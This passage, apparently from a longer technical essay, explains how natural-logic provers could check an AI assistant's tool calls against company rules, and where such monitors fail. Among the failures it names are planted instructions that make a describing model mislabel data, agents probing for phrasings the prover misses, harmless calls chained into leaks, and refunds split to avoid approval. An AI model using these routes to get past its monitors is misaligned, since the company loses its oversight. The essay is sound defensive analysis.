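| wanted to | may have happened | may have happened | independence |

A prover can use the table to show that "The assistant refused to send the invoices" entails "The assistant did not email the invoices." Deleting "refused to" gives alternation, and inserting "not" changes that to forward entailment. Replacing "send" with the more specific "email" gives reverse entailment, which becomes forward entailment under "not". The same reasoning applies to any other way of sending, which is useful when a rule forbids sending in general.

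"Failed to" and "refused to" support different inferences when negated. "The assistant did not fail to delete the file" entails that the assistant deleted it. "The assistant did not refuse to delete the file" does not entail this, since the assistant may have agreed and then run into an error.

The entry for "was permitted to" is a problem for a policy checker. MacCartney and Manning use it to prove that "We were not permitted to smoke" contradicts "We smoked Cuban cigars". That inference is right when a rule is restated as a description of an obedient assistant, but wrong for a report of events, because people and agents break rules. A prover that applied the entry to a log could infer from "The assistant was not permitted to send the records" that the assistant had not sent them, and so treat the prohibition as evidence of compliance. For logs, "was permitted to" should have the same entry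 as "wanted to".

Verbs such as "admit" cause a different difficulty. "The assistant did not admit that it had deleted the file" takes for granted, or presupposes, that the assistant deleted it, so it conflicts with "The assistant had not deleted the file." MacCartney explains that presuppositions survive negation in a way that his projection rules cannot represent. If removing "admitted that" gives forward entailment, "not" turns it into reverse entailment, and the prover returns neutral instead of contradiction. His program NatLog treats the removal as forward entailment anyway because that gives the right answer more often than not.

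### How long proofs lose information

The dashes in the join table mark joins after which several relations remain possible. MacCartney gives examples of alternation joined with alternation. Gasoline excludes water and water excludes petrol, yet gasoline is petrol. Roses exclude orchids and orchids exclude daisies, and roses also exclude daisies. Knowing that x and z both exclude y leaves five of the seven relations possible between x and z.

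Of the 49 possible joins, 17 have no single result. Eight of these are the dashes in the table, and the other nine involve independence. Longer chains can leave even more relations possible, until all seven are and the proof has established nothing. In MacCartney and Manning's computer simulation, chains of randomly chosen relations reached this state after five joins on average.

Random chains exaggerate the danger, because the edits in an actual proof are far from random. Joining forward entailments always gives forward entailment, no matter how many there are, and the proof about the email consists of three such edits and one negation. When a long proof fails, the cause is usually a single unsuitable edit. *Natural logic and textual inference* (MacCartney, 2014) describes this pattern in NatLog's errors on a test whose premises averaged 35 words. In a typical error, the first sentence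 did entail the second, and the proof had more than five edits, all but one or two of which NatLog had labeled as equivalence or forward entailment. Often it had treated a harmless insertion, such as "acts as" before "president", as new content, and that alone broke the proof.

MacCartney proposed making the system more forgiving by considering the share of edits that had gone well. A monitor that did this would no longer have a proof. It would be safer for the company to have actions described in short sentences that follow the wording of the rules, so that each proof needs few edits.

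Losing information does not by itself produce a false verdict. When a join is ambiguous, independence is always one of the possible relations, so NatLog records independence and returns neutral.

### The order of the edits

The order of the edits can determine whether a proof succeeds. In the proof about the refusal, the prover first deleted "refused to" and then inserted "not". If it inserts "not" first, it gets "The assistant refused not to send the invoices." "Refuse" projects negation as alternation, because nobody can both refuse to do something and refuse not to do it. Deleting "refused to" also gives alternation. Two alternations join to a dash, so the prover no longer finds the entailment.

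MacCartney found the same effect in a longer example, where two orders proved the entailment and a third left all seven relations possible. In many other cases the order makes no difference. For example, he tried all six orders of the edits from "The doctor didn't hesitate to recommend Prozac" to "The doctor recommended medication", and each proved the entailment. NatLog uses a fixed order, with most deletions first, then replacements, then edits to words such as "not", and most insertions last. A monitor with more time could try several orders and keep the most informative result, if no order can produce a false one.

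MacCartney could not guarantee this. An anonymous reviewer had proposed an imaginary adverb, "X-ly", that adds nothing to a sentence's meaning but reverses the direction of entailment. To get from "John runs X-ly" to "John moves", a prover can delete the adverb first, which yields forward entailment, or replace "runs" first, which yields reverse entailment. At least one of these results must be wrong. MacCartney knew of no such word in any language and doubted that one existed, but he had no proof that his method was sound. He argued that looking for such a proof would misconstrue natural logic, which he regarded as a model of informal reasoning.

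That attitude suits the study of everyday inference, but a monitor that blocks actions needs a sound method.

### Icard's reconstruction

Icard (2012), in *Inclusion and Exclusion in Natural Language*, proved soundness by rebuilding the system on Boolean lattices, which are structures with "and", "or", a bottom element 0 and a top element 1. For predicates, 0 is true of nothing and 1 is true of everything. Icard defines alternation as "x and y" = 0 and cover as "x or y" = 1. Negation is then alternation and cover together, and equivalence is entailment in both directions. Icard also drops the requirement that x and y lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the relations now apply to empty terms too, such as "refund over $500" in a week without large refunds.

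Icard's independence relation, unlike MacCartney and Manning's, holds between any two terms, so it carries no information. Each join can therefore have a single value, the strongest relation certain to hold, and each dash in the table becomes independence.

Icard also explains the projection rules. The upward and downward arrows alone cannot account for them. "Some" and "every" are both upward in their second position, but only "every" preserves alternation there. The difference lies in how a function f treats "and" and "or":

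- *Additive* functions satisfy f(x or y) = f(x) or f(y). "Some" is additive, because some refund is late or disputed exactly when some refund is late or some refund is disputed.
- *Multiplicative* functions satisfy f(x and y) = f(x) and f(y). "Every" is multiplicative in its second position, because every refund is late and disputed exactly when every refund is late and every refund is disputed.
- *Anti-additive* functions satisfy f(x or y) = f(x) and f(y). "No" is anti-additive, because no refund is late or disputed exactly when no refund is late and no refund is disputed.
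- *Anti-multiplicative* functions satisfy f(x and y) = f(x) or f(y). "Not every" is anti-multiplicative in its second position.

Suppose f is multiplicative, and x and y exclude each other. Then "f(x) and f(y)" equals f(x and y), which is f(0). If f(0) is false, f(x) and f(y) cannot both be true, so f preserves alternation. For "every refund", f(0) means every refund has a property that nothing has, which is false as long as there is a refund.

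Icard assumes that such an instance always exists, as NatLog does, but notes that the calculus does not depend on this choice. In a week with no refunds over $500, "Every refund over $500 was approved" and "Every refund over $500 was rejected" would both be true, but the assumption would make the prover treat them as contradictory. A company could avoid this error by recording "every" as merely increasing in its second position. The prover would then miss the valid contradictions in other weeks, unless it first checked that such a refund existed.

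The nine classes are one for each of the four properties, two for combinations of them, one each for plain increasing and decreasing functions, and one for functions without known properties. When functions are nested, Icard combines their classes using a fixed table, much as the monotonicity calculus multiplies signs. For instance, applying "not" to a multiplicative function gives an anti-multiplicative one, so "not every" is anti-multiplicative in its second argument.

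Icard proves that every relation the calculus derives is true whenever the relations it started from are true and each word belongs to its assigned class. Under these conditions, different orders of edits may yield weaker or stronger results but never a false one, so a monitor can safely keep the most informative result. The adverb "X-ly" is no longer a problem either, because a word that adds nothing to the meaning preserves the order of its arguments and so cannot belong to the class that reverses that order.

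The guarantee depends on putting each word in the right class. Icard lists "most" as multiplicative in its second position, but it is not. If six of ten refunds are large, six are late and two are both, then most are large and most are late, but it is false that most are both. The projection rule he draws from this classification is still correct, because two majorities of the same group always share a member, so "Most refunds were approved" excludes "Most refunds were rejected". *A Revised Projectivity Calculus for Inclusion and Exclusion Reasoning* (Chow, 2020) replaces Icard's four properties with ones that concern exclusion directly. "Most" qualifies under the new properties because it turns predicates that exclude each other into sentences that exclude each other. The revised calculus also proves some inferences that Icard's cannot.

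### What the method still cannot derive

Icard's calculus remains incomplete. It cannot derive "No job is dangerous" from "Every job is safe", even when it is given that "safe" and "dangerous" exclude each other. The same gap prevents a proof from "Every refund was approved" to "No refund was rejected". The prover has to replace "approved" with "rejected" and "every" with "no". In this order, each replacement gives alternation, and joining two alternations gives nothing useful. In the reverse order, the exclusion between "approved" and "rejected" does not carry through "no". The classes describe how "every" and "no" each respond to a change of predicate, but not how the meanings of the two words are related.

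MacCartney found a related failure with "Not all birds fly" and "Some birds do not fly". The sentences are equivalent, but all six orders of the three edits leave five relations possible. He noted that a prover could succeed if it treated changing "all" to "some" and inserting the second "not" as one edit, with negation as its relation, but he rejected this as ad hoc. That objection is weaker for a company's policy, which may use only a few sentence patterns. Engineers could prove each combined edit correct once and add it to the system.

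Rules that depend on several facts are harder to handle because the edit method starts from a single sentence. The policy's third rule requires a manager's approval for every refund over $500. To find a violation, a prover may need to combine one record showing that the assistant is paying a $600 refund with another showing that no manager has approved it. MacCartney's method has no general way to do this. It cannot even take "If a file contains customer records, the assistant encrypts it" and "This file contains customer records" and conclude that the assistant encrypts the file.

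Some additional premises can enter as word relations, as "Every customer invoice is a customer record" does in the proof about the email. For the refund, the program that writes the action description could merge the two records into "The assistant pays a $600 refund that no manager has approved." If the rule reads "The assistant does not pay a refund over $500 that no manager has approved", the proof needs only two edits. Replacing "a $600 refund" with "a refund over $500" gives forward entailment, and inserting "not" changes the relation to alternation, so the description contradicts the rule. But the program combines the facts before the proof begins, so the proof cannot show whether the program matched the approval record to the right refund.

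## From a tool call to a verdict: why violations are easier to prove than compliance

The proofs about the email started from a finished sentence. A monitor starts from something like this:

`send_email(to: ["J. Meyer"], cc: ["billing-team"], attachments: ["inv_0412.pdf", "inv_0413.pdf"], body: "Here are the files you asked for.")`

The words "auditor", "customer" and "invoice" do not occur in the call. Someone or something has to turn it into an action description.

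### Three ways to write the description

The simplest method is a template. For each tool, an engineer writes a sentence with gaps, such as "The assistant emails [attachments] to [recipients]", and a program fills them from the call's arguments. Company databases supply the nouns. For example, the staff directory shows that J. Meyer is an outside auditor, and the document store shows that the two files are customers' invoices. Because the wording is fixed, engineers can check the parse and the arrows once per template, so the monitor doesn't have to rely on a parser to handle a new sentence at every call. Engineers can also use the policy's words in the template, which shortens the proofs.

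A template leaves out any detail it has no gap for. If the assistant pastes a customer's address into the body of the email, the sentence about the attachments is still true, but it omits the violation. Templates are also nearly useless for a tool that runs arbitrary commands, because its only argument is a program and the sentence "The assistant runs a command" matches no rule. With templates, the company has to trust the engineers who wrote them and the databases used to fill them in.

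A language model can read the body of an email, or work out that a command copies a folder to an outside server. But it may overlook a second attachment, or call a customer list "a spreadsheet", which is true but hides the violation. An attacker who wrote some of the text the model reads could also plant an instruction to describe the attachment as a lunch menu. The verdict therefore depends on the model's paraphrase, even if the prover is sound.

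The third source is the agent's own account of its actions. This is easy to obtain and may include the purpose of the call, but it comes from the system under inspection. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which argues that safe text does not guarantee safe tool calls, distinguishes models that query personal data but keep it out of their answers from models that include it. It treats the query itself as the violation because, in real use, the query reaches the data source as soon as it executes. An agent that queried the data but kept it out of its answer could therefore truthfully report that it had disclosed nothing to the user. A monitor should treat an admission as a reason to block the call, but should not count a denial as evidence of compliance.

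The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) concludes that safer tool use depends less on a model's reading of natural language than on interfaces that make the meaning and scope of an action explicit. This favours templates wherever a tool has structured arguments. For free text, a language model could answer a closed question, such as whether the body contains customer data (yes, no or unclear), and a program could insert the answer into the template.

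### Records and contracts

Two recent monitors represent actions without sentences, and a template could use either representation. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces each call to a finite set of records, each with a short list of possible values. A program computes some records directly, such as whether an earlier request for approval is still open. A language model supplies others, such as whether an argument came from untrusted text. The records leave out names and addresses, so one policy can cover many recipients.

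*SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) keeps each tool call's arguments and gives each tool a contract, with a precondition that the inputs must meet and a postcondition that the output must meet. For example, a payment tool may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number. Because the arguments are kept, a rule can require that an agent has checked the flights of the same reservation it wants to cancel.

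Records are easy to turn into sentences, but the description cannot include a fact that has no record. The wording may also not match, since "an untrusted destination" may not mean the same as "someone outside the company". Until the call runs, "The assistant emails the invoices" is a prediction, and the tool's contract is the reason to believe that the tool will do what the verb "emails" describes. Soteria's guarantees therefore assume that the contracts describe the tools faithfully. The system compares each result with the postcondition and aborts if they disagree, but an email will already have been sent by then.

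Linguists face a similar choice. In a keynote abstract in *The 5th Workshop on Natural Logic Meets Machine Learning (NALOMA)* (2025), Aaron Steven White compares describing situations in fixed symbolic schemes with describing them in plain sentences, which spares researchers the work of designing a scheme. He thinks the field should eventually use sentences, but he finds that schemes still help as a support for describing complex situations made up of smaller ones, such as building a house.

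### Dropping "by email" and "on Monday"

Suppose the template yields "The assistant sends two customers' invoices to an outside auditor by email on Monday." The rule mentions neither email nor Monday, so the prover has to delete both phrases. The philosopher Donald Davidson explained in 1967 why it may. On his analysis, a sentence about an action is true if there is an event that fits it. In a version that also separates out the agent and the object, the description becomes:

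∃e (sending(e) ∧ agent(e, the assistant) ∧ object(e, two customers' invoices) ∧ recipient(e, an outside auditor) ∧ by(e, email) ∧ on(e, Monday))

An event that meets all six conditions also meets the first four, so the shorter sentence must be true. Ludwig's *Adverbs of Action and Logical Form* explains the problem with instead treating "sends" as a relation with one place for every phrase. "Sends the invoices" and "sends the invoices by email" would then contain two different verbs, and nothing in their form would connect them. Since speakers can always add another phrase, they would have to learn infinitely many verbs.

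The prover doesn't need to write the formula, but it must identify which phrases add a separate condition. "In a simulation" does not, because an assistant that emails a file in a simulation has not actually emailed it. "Former" does not either, because a former employee is not an employee. MacCartney admits that he has no complete classification of such adjectives, but engineers who write templates can avoid the problem by listing every modifier they use.

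The prover can delete other modifiers, but it must do so before it changes the verb. Ludwig points out that a slow crossing of the Channel may be a fast swim. Similarly, a quick refund may be a slow answer to a complaint, so the prover must not infer "quickly answers the complaint" from "quickly refunds the customer", even if the refund is the answer. The same applies to "intentionally", because an assistant can intentionally email a file that contains customer records without intentionally emailing customer records.

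The verb in a rule may not cover delegated actions. Ludwig notes that someone who tells another person to cut the roast has not cut it. Likewise, an assistant that tells a second agent to send the invoices may not count as sending them, so a rule against sending invoices should also forbid getting someone else to send them.

### The direction of the test

What the prover has to derive from the description depends on the kind of rule:

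| Kind of rule | To prove a violation, derive that | To prove compliance, derive that |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | the forbidden act occurs | the forbidden act does not occur |
| Obligation | the required act is missing | the required act occurs |
| Permission | (a permission cannot be broken) | the call is a permitted act and nothing more |

A prohibition is kept only if no event of a certain kind occurs, so a single such event is enough to break it. An action description states that an event occurred. To prove a violation, the prover makes the description more general, by dropping modifiers and replacing words, until it states the forbidden act. The proof about the outside auditor did this in three steps. A list of harmless events can't prove that the assistant complied, because the assistant may also have done something not on the list.

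For obligations, compliance is easier to prove than a violation. The policy's third rule requires a manager's approval for a $600 refund. The prover can derive "A manager approved the refund" from "Dana Ruiz, the regional manager, approved the $600 refund by phone on Tuesday" by dropping the details. To prove a violation, it would have to show that no manager approved the refund. A missing entry in the approval log shows this only if every approval goes into the log.

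Tense matters for approvals, but MacCartney treats all changes of tense and auxiliary verbs as preserving meaning, an assumption he calls "perhaps dubious". A prover built this way could infer "A manager approved the refund" from "A manager will approve the refund", and the monitor would release the money before the manager had approved it.

Some rules require an agent to do something later, such as reading a file back after writing it. The write itself does not break such a rule, so a monitor that checks only the current call finds no violation. Soteria checks for outstanding obligations of this kind when the task ends.

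Permissions raise logical puzzles about "may", but a company can treat them as a list of what is allowed and block everything else. ActGov, for example, blocks calls outside the permissions for a task. The prover can then try to prove compliance by generalizing the description of a call until it states a permitted act. But generalizing may drop details that matter. "The assistant emails the invoices to an employee and an outside auditor" entails "The assistant emails the invoices to an employee", so a permission to email employees would seem to cover the call.

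### The second recipient

Suppose the assistant sends the invoices to Ana in billing, and the template yields "The assistant sends the invoices to an employee." This sentence doesn't prove compliance, even though no employee is an outsider. "An" works like "some", which turns the alternation between "employee" and "outsider" into independence, and "sends" also blocks the exclusion.

The verdict is therefore correctly neutral, because J. Meyer may be on the copy line. A more powerful prover would return the same verdict, since the sentence is consistent with J. Meyer being copied or not. Adding details such as "by email on Monday" does not help, because they narrow down the event without excluding another recipient.

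The prover needs a sentence about all the recipients, such as "Every recipient of this email is an employee." It can then prove compliance in three lines:

1. No employee is an outsider.
2. Recipient of this email ≤ employee.
3. No recipient of this email is an outsider.

The company supplies line 1. Line 2 restates the new description as an order fact. Line 3 follows because "no" is decreasing in its first position. Everyone the call sends something to is a recipient, so the call sends nothing to an outsider.

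Starting the proof from the company's sentence matters because a prover that tries to edit "Every recipient is an employee" into "No recipient is an outsider" faces the same gap as between "Every refund was approved" and "No refund was rejected".

A sentence that covers everything in the email would also work. If nothing in the email is a customer record, the email satisfies the rule no matter who receives it.

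The monitor must also show that the email breaks neither of the other two rules. For this it needs a sentence about the individual call rather than the assistant, because an assistant that sends an email may also delete a file. MacCartney similarly notes that a person could force someone to tango and to waltz in one evening, but not in a single act. If every call performs just one kind of act, "Call 17 is an email" entails "Call 17 is not a deletion", just as "Stimpy is a cat" entails "Stimpy is not a dog." The same proof works for refunds. Engineers have to make sure that each tool performs only one kind of act per call. An email tool that deletes the attached files after sending them would violate this assumption.

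Only the system that executes the call can confirm these exhaustive sentences. The agent has the list of recipients it wrote, but it may have no way to tell that "billing-team" is a mailing list that includes an outside contractor, or that a forwarding rule copies Ana's mail to a private account. The mail server can look up both. It should expand the recipient list, produce the sentence, and then send the email to exactly the people on the expanded list, since someone could join the mailing list between the check and the sending.

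Even then, the proof covers only one call. It supports a conclusion about the assistant's conduct only if every action passes through the monitor, which Zhang and colleagues state as an assumption of their system.

### When the verdict is neutral

Many calls will end with no proof of either violation or compliance, often because the lexicon is missing just one fact. The company then has to block the call, allow it or ask a person.

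Blocking actions enforces the rules but also prevents useful work. ActGov gives an idea of how much, although it uses no natural logic. On one benchmark, agents completed 60 percent of ordinary tasks under policies developed for that benchmark. Under policies developed for another benchmark, no attack succeeded, but agents completed only 10 percent of the ordinary tasks. A block can also stop an agent partway through a task, as He and colleagues point out. An assistant that has cancelled an order but cannot pay the refund may leave the customer worse off than if it had never started.

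*AgentBoundary* (2026) counts needless caution as a failure in its own right. An agent fails this way if it leaves the task undone by refusing, stopping or avoiding a necessary step when a safe action was available. The record must show that the agent misjudged safety or permissions, because lack of skill alone does not count. A monitor that blocks every neutral call would cause the same kind of failure from outside the agent.

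If the company allows neutral calls, each gap in the lexicon becomes a gap in the policy. For example, if the lexicon doesn't include the fact that customers' invoices are customer records, the email to the auditor goes out. An agent that can retry until something works won't just hit these gaps by accident. It will tend to settle on the tools and phrasings that the prover can't handle.

The remaining option for a neutral verdict is to ask a person. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues use to generate policies lists "require approval" and "escalate" as possible verdicts, along with "allow" and "deny". If an assistant makes 2,000 tool calls a day and 5 percent of them end in neutral verdicts, someone has to answer 100 questions a day and may soon start approving the calls without reading them.

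Natural logic has an advantage here because a failed proof can show which edit lacked a useful relation. The monitor can then ask someone at the company "Are customers' invoices customer records?" instead of "Is this email all right?" and save the answer in the lexicon, so the question only has to be answered once. Questions about a single event, such as whether a manager approved this refund, will need a new answer for each event.

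The best default probably differs by tool. Asking makes sense before an assistant sends data out, pays money or deletes a file, because these acts are hard to undo. The company could let the assistant read ordinary internal documents without asking. Queries to outside services need more caution, since the query itself may contain customer data.

### Harmless calls that add up

A monitor can approve every tool call and still miss that the sequence is harmful. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes an agent whose task is to summarize customer feedback and share it with the team. Searching the customer records is a reasonable first step, but the paper calls the whole sequence, from data access to outside communication, a textbook data leak.

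*SciTrace* (2026) examines scientific tasks in which an existing monitor approved every call but GPT-4o judged the whole run unsafe. In one, the agent queried a database of pathogen genomes, searched for sites linked to antibiotic resistance, and requested a protein structure prediction. A check on the sequence of calls blocked the third call. The check caught 78.8 percent of such cases, but because GPT-4o decided which runs were unsafe, this figure measures agreement with GPT-4o.

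Davidson's analysis explains why a prover that takes one description at a time has this problem. "The assistant reads customer records" and "The assistant emails a summary to an outside auditor" describe two events. The prover cannot merge the conditions on one event with those on the other, and it would be unsound if it did. For example, an assistant that reads customer records and then emails a lunch menu has not emailed customer records.

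The description must include the source of the summary to connect the events, as in "The assistant emails a summary compiled from customer records." Soteria can supply this kind of fact. It checks each proposed call together with all earlier ones, and its rules can refer to the flow of data between them. For example, a rule can require that a refund amount come from a reservation lookup. Tracking the source is harder when the agent writes the summary itself, because anything it has read may have influenced the text.

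The company must also decide whether a summary compiled from customer records is a customer record. If it is, the monitor will block a harmless quarterly total. If it isn't, the assistant can send out a table of customers' names by labeling it a summary.

Some sequences of actions break no rule. If the assistant splits a $900 refund into two payments of $450, neither needs approval, because the rule covers only refunds over $500. A sound prover could certify both. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) concludes from such patterns that assessing steps in isolation is not enough, but here the fault lies in the policy. The company needs another rule, such as "The assistant does not bring a customer's weekly refunds above $500 without a manager's approval." A program then has to add up the payments, check for approvals, and write "The assistant brings the customer's weekly refunds to $900 without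 a manager's approval." The prover can show in two edits that this sentence violates the new rule.

This works only for combinations that someone at the company has thought of in advance. Attackers look for the others. *Mind the GAP* cites work in which attackers combined individually harmless calls into harmful sequences with a success rate above 90 percent.

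## Which policy language falls outside natural logic

Each of the three example rules is easy to rewrite as a description of an obedient assistant, without the word "must". Much other policy language is harder to rewrite this way. Companies write permissions, exceptions, deadlines and references to other clauses, and they use words such as "sensitive" that leave many cases open. Rewording is enough to let a natural logic prover handle some of these constructions, but others need a different kind of reasoning.

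### "Must" and Ross's paradox

A prover that keeps "must" in the sentence needs an arrow for it. Von Fintel (2012), in *The best we can (expect to) get?*, defends the classic account of such words, on which "The assistant must encrypt the file" is true if the assistant encrypts the file in all the best possible worlds. The best worlds are those that come closest to what the rules require, given the circumstances that nobody can now change. "May" requires only that the assistant encrypts the file in at least one of these worlds. Under this account, both words create upward positions, because in any world where the assistant encrypts the file, it also does anything more general that encrypting the file implies.

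In 1941 the philosopher Alf Ross pointed out that, because anyone who mails a letter has mailed it or burned it, "You must mail the letter" yields "You must mail the letter or burn it." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* describes an offender who burns the letter and takes credit for having done one thing right. Likewise, "The assistant must encrypt the file" yields "The assistant must encrypt the file or delete it." An assistant that deletes the file satisfies the weakened rule and breaks the original. The problem also arises without "or". "The assistant must notify the security team" yields "The assistant must notify someone", which an email to the customer would satisfy.

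An action that breaks a weakened rule also breaks the original, so a prover looking for a violation could safely narrow the rule about customer records to one about two customers' invoices. But an action that complies with the weakened rule may still break the original. The simplest safe practice is to test only the original rule and let the prover reword the action description instead.

Linguists disagree about whether the inference to "mail it or burn it" is valid. Von Fintel thinks it is, and that people balk because they infer from the mention of burning that the speaker is offering a choice, which isn't part of the meaning of "must". He argues that "You don't have to bring alcohol, but you do have to bring wine" sounds absurd because "have to" is upward, so having to bring wine entails having to bring alcohol.

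Cariani's *Deontic Logic and Natural Language* surveys the case against the upward account. In a story by Frank Jackson, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book but would never write the review if he accepted. It seems true that he ought to accept and write, but false that he ought to accept. Von Fintel replies that we consider different possibilities when we make the two judgements, and that "Procrastinate ought to accept and write, but he ought not to accept" sounds contradictory. Cariani grants that critics of the upward account, himself included, have done little to explain why it sounds that way.

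The debate doesn't have to be settled before someone builds a monitor, since even von Fintel warns that upward inferences in ordinary language are not always safe. An office task can raise the same problem as Procrastinate's case. From "The assistant must export the records and encrypt the export", the upward rule yields "The assistant must export the records". An assistant that exports the records without encrypting the export satisfies this derived requirement while violating the original one.

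Another old puzzle is worse for a policy checker. If Jones must help Smith, who has been robbed, the upward rule seems to imply that the robbery was required too. By the same reasoning, "The assistant must report a leak that it has caused" would require the assistant to cause a leak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some logicians respond by dropping the upward rule, while others say that the sentence is really a conditional, meaning that if there has been a leak, the assistant must report it. Policy authors can avoid the problem by writing the conditional explicitly.

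### "May" and free choice

Permissions cause trouble in both directions. The logician Georg Henrik von Wright observed that someone who says "you may work or relax" normally permits each of the two. Logicians call this free-choice permission. It looks harmless, but it can't be combined with an upward "may":

1. The assistant may send newsletters.
2. So it may send newsletters or customer records, because "may" is upward.
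3. So it may send customer records, by free choice.

*Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2019) shows that in any logic with both rules, a single permission permits everything, and no prohibition can be consistent with it.

Von Fintel would reject step 3, because he treats free choice as something hearers infer from what the speaker chose to say. Other linguists, such as Maria Aloni, build it into the meaning of the sentence. Governatori and Rotolo reject step 2 for permissions and restrict step 3 to the alternatives that no rule forbids. In their example, a shop lets online customers either exchange clothes that do not fit or keep them and take a refund of 10, but not both. Customers who exchange must return the original packaging. A logic with no form of free choice cannot infer "may exchange" from "may exchange or take a refund", so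 it cannot derive the duty to return the packaging.

The cautious approach for a gate is to leave free choice out of the prover and have the company write a separate permission for each alternative. The company should also state whether the assistant may do both. "You may eat an apple or a pear" does not permit eating both, and a customer-service agent that may offer a refund or a voucher should probably not offer both.

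A permission to share records raises the same difficulty without any "or". On the classic account, "The assistant may share records" is true if the assistant shares some records in one of the best worlds, such as an order history with the customer who placed the order. This does not imply that the assistant may share medical records, or share anything on a public website. "Records" is in an upward position, so a prover must not replace it with a narrower term.

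But every actual call shares particular records in a particular way, so a permission read like this never clears a call. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stronger notion, on which an act is permitted only if every way of performing it avoids a violation. Such a permission does carry over to every kind of sharing, but hardly any useful act qualifies because there is nearly always some forbidden way to do it. Companies usually mean something in between, where sharing is fine unless another rule forbids that kind of sharing. A prover can't determine this from the permission alone, so the monitor has to check the call against every prohibition in the policy.

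### Exceptions

Suppose the company splits its second rule in two. Page one of the policy reads "The assistant deletes no files", and a note on page three lets owners approve the deletion of their own files. For a proposed deletion, the template yields "The assistant deletes a file with the owner's approval." This entails "The assistant deletes a file", which contradicts the sentence on page one. The monitor therefore blocks a deletion that the policy allows, even though every step of the proof is valid.

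In classical logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion, so the note on page three cannot cancel the contradiction. People instead treat a rule like "Do not delete files" as a default and withdraw it when they learn of an exception. Logicians call this defeasible reasoning.

Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LOGicalThought*, represent exceptions explicitly. A language model translates guidelines into a logic program with default rules, exceptions and statements of priority. For the deletion, the program would contain something like this:

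- Default: deleting a file is forbidden.
- Exception: deleting a file with its owner's approval is allowed.
- Priority: the exception overrides the default.

The system outperformed the strongest baseline by up to 5.5 percent on problems with exceptions and up to 13.2 percent on "if–then" problems, in tests covering contracts, tax law, clinical trials and the rules of Dungeons & Dragons. A language model reads the program and its output and then gives the verdict, so the system does not supply proofs. The system also discards any rule that fails to compile. If that rule is an exception, the default applies to cases the exception should cover.

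Natural logic has no counterpart to "overrides", so the exception has to go inside the rule, as in the original wording, "The assistant deletes no file without the owner's approval." If the prover now drops "with the owner's approval" from the description, the result is merely neutral toward the rule. This works for a short, closed list of exceptions but not for "unless circumstances justify it", and it becomes clumsy when exceptions have their own exceptions.

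One rule can also override another without a written exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and must rush a choking child to the hospital. The duty to the child plainly takes priority, but standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation, cannot represent that. If two obligations contradict each other, it implies that everything is obligatory. The edit method avoids this result because it compares the action with one rule at a time. But if one rule requires a reply to every customer within the hour and another forbids all outgoing mail during a security incident, the monitor will still find a violation whatever the assistant does, unless the company ranks the rules.

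### Conditionals

Textbook logic treats "if p, then q" as true whenever p is false or q is true. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, note that almost all specialists reject this as an account of ordinary "if". Under the textbook definition, "No student will fail if she studies hard" would entail that every student will study hard. The rule "No file is deleted if it is under legal hold" would likewise entail that every file is under legal hold.

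In the theory of the linguist Angelika Kratzer, which Cariani presents as the standard one, "if" narrows the set of cases that another word ranges over. In "If you have the permit, you may fix your sidewalk", it limits "may" to the cases in which you have the permit. This suggests rewriting conditionals for natural logic by moving the condition into a relative clause, where the arrows are known, as in "No file that is under legal hold is deleted".

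Turning an "if" into a relative clause also makes the rule stricter. From "Every customer who asks for a refund gets one", a prover can infer that every customer who asks for a refund and has already received it gets one. Ordinary conditionals may not support this kind of inference. Holliday and colleagues list it as disputed, with the example of a match that will light if struck but not if it has been soaked in water. Whoever rewrites the rule therefore has to add the exceptions that readers would have supplied.

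Policies also contain rules about what to do after a violation, such as "Never send customer records to outsiders. If the assistant does send them, it notifies the security team." According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, such sets of sentences seem consistent but become inconsistent in many deontic logics. A related error occurs when a rule is restated as a description. If the prover takes "The assistant never sends customer records to outsiders" as a fact, it will conclude that the condition for notifying the security team can never be met. As with "was permitted to", the prover must not treat a rule as evidence of what happened.

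### Numbers, time and order

Natural logic can use the order of numbers but cannot add or multiply them, so a rule that charges $50 for each extra bag needs an arithmetic solver. Moss and his collaborators have extended the syllogism to comparisons of size, such as "There are at least as many p as q" and "Most p are q". Such logics would rarely help a monitor, because comparing totals doesn't show whether each action was approved. For example, a log with ten refunds and ten approvals has at least as many approvals as refunds, even if one refund has two approvals and another has none.

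A prover can treat "earlier than" as a comparative, so if the approval came earlier than the invoice and the invoice earlier than the payment, it can infer that the approval came earlier than the payment. But "within 24 hours" requires a clock and subtraction, and rules with "until" or "each time" describe a whole sequence of events, while the prover compares two sentences.

Obligations also change as people create, acquire and discharge them, and permissions can run out. In τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated customers, the shop's policy allows one exchange per order and tells the agent to collect all the items first. In one run, a customer mentioned at the start that they had a couple of exchanges to make, but the agent exchanged the keyboard first and then could not exchange the thermostat from the same order. The description "The agent exchanges a keyboard" doesn't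 contradict any rule. A checker could catch the mistake only if the description also included the fact that the customer had another item to exchange.

### Cross-references, vague terms and missing words

The airline policy in τ-bench lets some customers cancel a flight if they have bought travel insurance "and the condition is met". The condition is in an earlier section, which covers cancellations for health or weather reasons. A proof that links one description to one rule can't use text from another section, so someone has to copy the condition into the rule and update the copy whenever the original changes. Another clause requires the agent to deny requests that violate the policy, so it depends on all the other clauses at once. A program can apply it by collecting the verdicts on each of them, but a chain of edits can't combine verdicts in this way.

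Vague words do not prevent inferences that depend only on grammar. "The assistant sends no sensitive records" entails "The assistant sends no sensitive medical records", whatever "sensitive" means. But the prover cannot establish that a particular record is sensitive unless the company supplies clear cases, such as "Every medical record is a sensitive record". It can then find violations that involve those cases. The result for any other record is neutral unless the company also lists that record as not sensitive.

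A prover can't safely extend a word like "reasonable" in small steps. If it accepted the rule that adding $1 to a reasonable goodwill payment leaves it reasonable, it could start from $20 and prove that a payment of a million dollars is reasonable. The company needs to set a limit, even though any exact figure will look arbitrary. Words of size depend on the noun, as "quickly" depends on the verb, so "large invoice" ≤ "large document" is not a safe order fact.

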